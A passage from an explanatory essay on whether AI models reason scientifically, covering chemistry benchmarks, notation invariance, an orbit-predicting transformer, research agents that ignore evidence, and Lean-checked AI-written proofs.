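*FGBench* (2025) tests for such differences more directly by asking how particular chemical groups affect a molecule's properties, and some of its questions compare two molecules. The leading models of the time struggled on a set of about 7,000 questions. Bartmann and colleagues object that the answers come from MoleculeNet, a collection that models have often been trained on. But that exposure would normally raise scores, so it doesn't explain the poor results.

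### Pointing to the right atoms

MolecularIQ tests whether a model can work from a molecule's structure. It has 5,111 questions about 849 molecules, and software can calculate every answer from the network of atoms and bonds. A model has to count a feature, list the numbered atoms that form it, or write a molecule that has it.

A model may use a shortcut to get a count right. If most molecules in a test have three rings, it can do well by always answering three. That guess is useless when the question asks which atoms are in the rings. Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them.

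| Model | Overall | Counting | Locating atoms | Writing a molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning setting | 47.5 | 46.8 | 42.5 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.2 | 37.1 | 34.5 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.1 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 45.5 |
| ChemDFM-R 14B | 8.7 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Ether0 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 17.5 |

The best models did only slightly worse at locating atoms than at counting them, so most of their correct counts probably came from finding the right parts of the molecule. The chemistry model ChemDFM-R scored more than three quarters lower at locating than at counting. It may have guessed many of its correct counts, but trouble with the answer format could also have contributed to the drop. On average, the chemistry models gave answers in a valid format 18 percentage points less often than the general models they were built from.

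Bartmann and colleagues describe their questions as a minimum that any model should meet if it has internalised molecular structure. The best model scored 47.5%, well short of that minimum, but many questions have up to five parts and count as correct only if every part is right. A model that got each part right 90% of the time, independently, would answer only 59% of the five-part questions correctly. The test also did not include the strongest closed models.

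MolecularIQ also tests invariance. Nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, can be written as `NC(=O)c1cccnc1` or `NC(=O)c8cccnc8`, because the digit only shows where the ring closes. The ten best models scored lower when the ring digits were changed, when the atoms were reordered, and when the ring's double bonds were written explicitly. If a model reads the string with 1s but fails on the one with 8s, it is hard to blame the failure on not knowing the notation.

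Yet these models were also the best at locating atoms. They evidently worked from the structure to some extent, but still depended on familiar ways of writing it. A consistency score alone would have shown that dependence but not their ability to use the structure.

### When a familiar quantity is disguised

A model can also get the right answer without doing what the tester meant to test. *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (2026) examined how well seven language models learn to predict a number from examples in the prompt. The models predicted molecular weight almost perfectly, but did worse when the researchers applied a nonlinear transformation to the values. Conventional machine-learning methods were more robust across 56 transformed tasks, and overtook the language models on some.

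To see why a transformation might matter, suppose the prompt pairs ethanol with 46.07 and aspirin with 180.16. A language model may recognise these numbers as molecular weights and add up the atomic weights in the next molecule, without learning anything from the examples. Replacing each weight w with (w/100)² changes ethanol's number to 0.21 and aspirin's to 3.25. The answer still depends only on the molecule's weight, but the numbers no longer look familiar, so the model has to find the rule from the examples.

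Adding up atomic weights is the correct way to calculate a molecular weight, and a chemist would do the same. It is a shortcut only if the aim is to test learning from examples. The models may have done worse on the transformed values because they are bad at fitting curves, not because they know little about molecules. Still, the near-perfect score on ordinary weights didn't measure an ability to learn new relationships. Comparing notations wouldn't have revealed this, since a model that adds up atomic weights correctly gets the same total from a name and a SMILES string.

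### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict very accurately where planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the laws behind them.

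They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force follows

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law the predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as

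F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

The task may have been harder than it looks, because a planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass when its sun is much heavier. The orbit therefore provides little information about one of the two masses in the formula. This could explain some of the errors, but not why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the model could work out from the positions it was given.

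The follow-up paper *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure is still unclear. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a graph neural network did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

The same study offers a more demanding version of the consistency test. The researchers repeatedly train a model on small sets of made-up answers and look at how it extends them to new inputs. With yes-or-no answers, they measure two things:

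- respecting state = the probability of the same prediction for two inputs that represent the same state of the world
- distinguishing state = 1 − the probability of the same prediction for two inputs that represent different states

The first is a form of invariance and the second is a form of sensitivity. A model that always gives the same prediction scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

For molecules, a researcher could randomly label 100 drugs yes or no, teach a model the labels using only the common names, and then ask for the labels using the SMILES strings. The model could not have seen these labels in its earlier training, so if its answers matched them more often than chance, it must have connected the strings with the names.

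Vafa and colleagues ran their test on models trained on the board game Othello. The models' preferred move was legal about 90% of the time or more, but on new tasks they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They seem to have learned differences between boards better when those differences help to predict the next move.

### Research agents that ignore their own results

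Claims that AI does science are usually about agents, language models that can use tools such as databases and simulations and act on what they return. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes an AI scientific assistant, which helps with parts of the work under close human direction, from an AI Scientist, which forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses, all with some autonomy. An agent could read every chemical notation equally well and still be unable to do an AI Scientist's work.

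Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents handle evidence. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields. In one task, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions by adding reagents to a simulated solution and observing the results. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the agents' written reasoning as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and link the steps that depended on one another.

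| Pattern | Share of runs in the sample |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after evidence against it | 26% |
| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Some of the unused results may not have mattered, since agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflows (82% of runs) and less often in tasks that required them to test hypotheses (60%). We also can't tell from these figures alone how far the agents fall short of human chemists, who overlook results too. The labels seem fairly reliable, since they matched experts' labels 95.7% of the time in a check of 25 runs, but they cover only what the agents wrote down. All three models also have more capable successors.

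The agents' unreliability is easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on the labels. In the tasks on identifying ions and working out molecular structures, the chance that an agent would succeed on all of four to six attempts was below 5%. Even an agent with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt would succeed six times in a row only about 5% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the surrounding software accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability.

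*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on whole research projects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

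The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those in the original research, but then rejected their hypotheses on the basis of small or artificial datasets. In dozens of rounds of automated review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly added caveats instead of acting on the criticism, which resembles the way evidence was ignored in the other study. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures occurred.

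Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But blind review has problems too. When two committees of a leading AI conference judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

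### What a machine-checked proof establishes

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include claimed solutions to several famous problems, and that mathematicians have not yet confirmed these solutions.

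Many of the proofs, though not all, have a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Checking one works like this:

1. Someone, or the model itself, writes the theorem as a precise statement in Lean.
2. The proof is broken into steps small enough for a fixed set of logical rules.
3. Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms, from earlier theorems or from earlier steps, and rejects the proof if one doesn't.

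Lean's check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Even if a model found the proof by trying combinations at random, the theorem is still true. Lean lets an author mark a gap with the word "sorry", so a reader should make sure that none remain. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs OpenAI released in August contained none.

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because natural numbers can't be negative. A formula can look right but mean something else. Results without a Lean version need ordinary review, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without experts.

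A checked proof also doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families of related results. For the August proofs, it released what it called a model's "narration of its thinking process" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). A narration may be accurate, but Lean can't confirm this because it checks only the proof.

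A proof also doesn't show how the model would do on the next problem. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say in August how many problems the model had failed to solve. The October figure of 4,000 helps, but it isn't enough to calculate a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and one family can contain several results.

These proofs also limit the claim that invariance is necessary. A model might prove a theorem under one wording of the problem and fail under another. That would be a reason to doubt its reasoning, but the proof would still be valid. Invariance may be necessary for rigorous reasoning but not for producing correct results, provided that something else catches the mistakes.

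### Are reliable results enough?

Some people would say that science needs only reliable results, since Kepler's ellipses were valuable before anyone could explain them and a thermometer is useful although it has no understanding of heat. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that if AI systems keep succeeding at science, this will suggest that scientific reasoning depends less on explicit models of the world than people have assumed. Discovery, which used to come with understanding, might then happen without it. But the essay still treats understanding as necessary, because people would have to put the machines' discoveries into terms that human scientists can understand and value.

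Others reply that a model's results on new cases can't be trusted unless it understands the subject. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that if an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring evidence against it, the reliability of its results on new problems is unknown. That reliability could still be high, and a long record of success on varied new problems could establish this without any inspection of the agent's reasoning.

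It is hard to tell which problems the record covers. The orbit model had an almost perfect record on new solar systems, but that record didn't show how well it would do on questions about forces. The chemistry models that Li and colleagues tested did well on molecules from their training data but could do much worse on molecules one edit away. In both cases, the new questions seemed closely related to the old ones, and researchers could find the difference in performance only by testing further.

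A model's understanding matters less when someone checks each result before relying on it. Lean can check a proof quickly and almost conclusively, so the model's grasp of mathematics hardly affects whether we should believe the theorem. Chemists seldom have such a check. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 new compounds by how well they should work as a drug, and a laboratory makes and tests the top ten. The experiments will show whether those ten work, whatever the model understands. But the laboratory has also rejected the other 990 without testing them, based only on the model's predictions.
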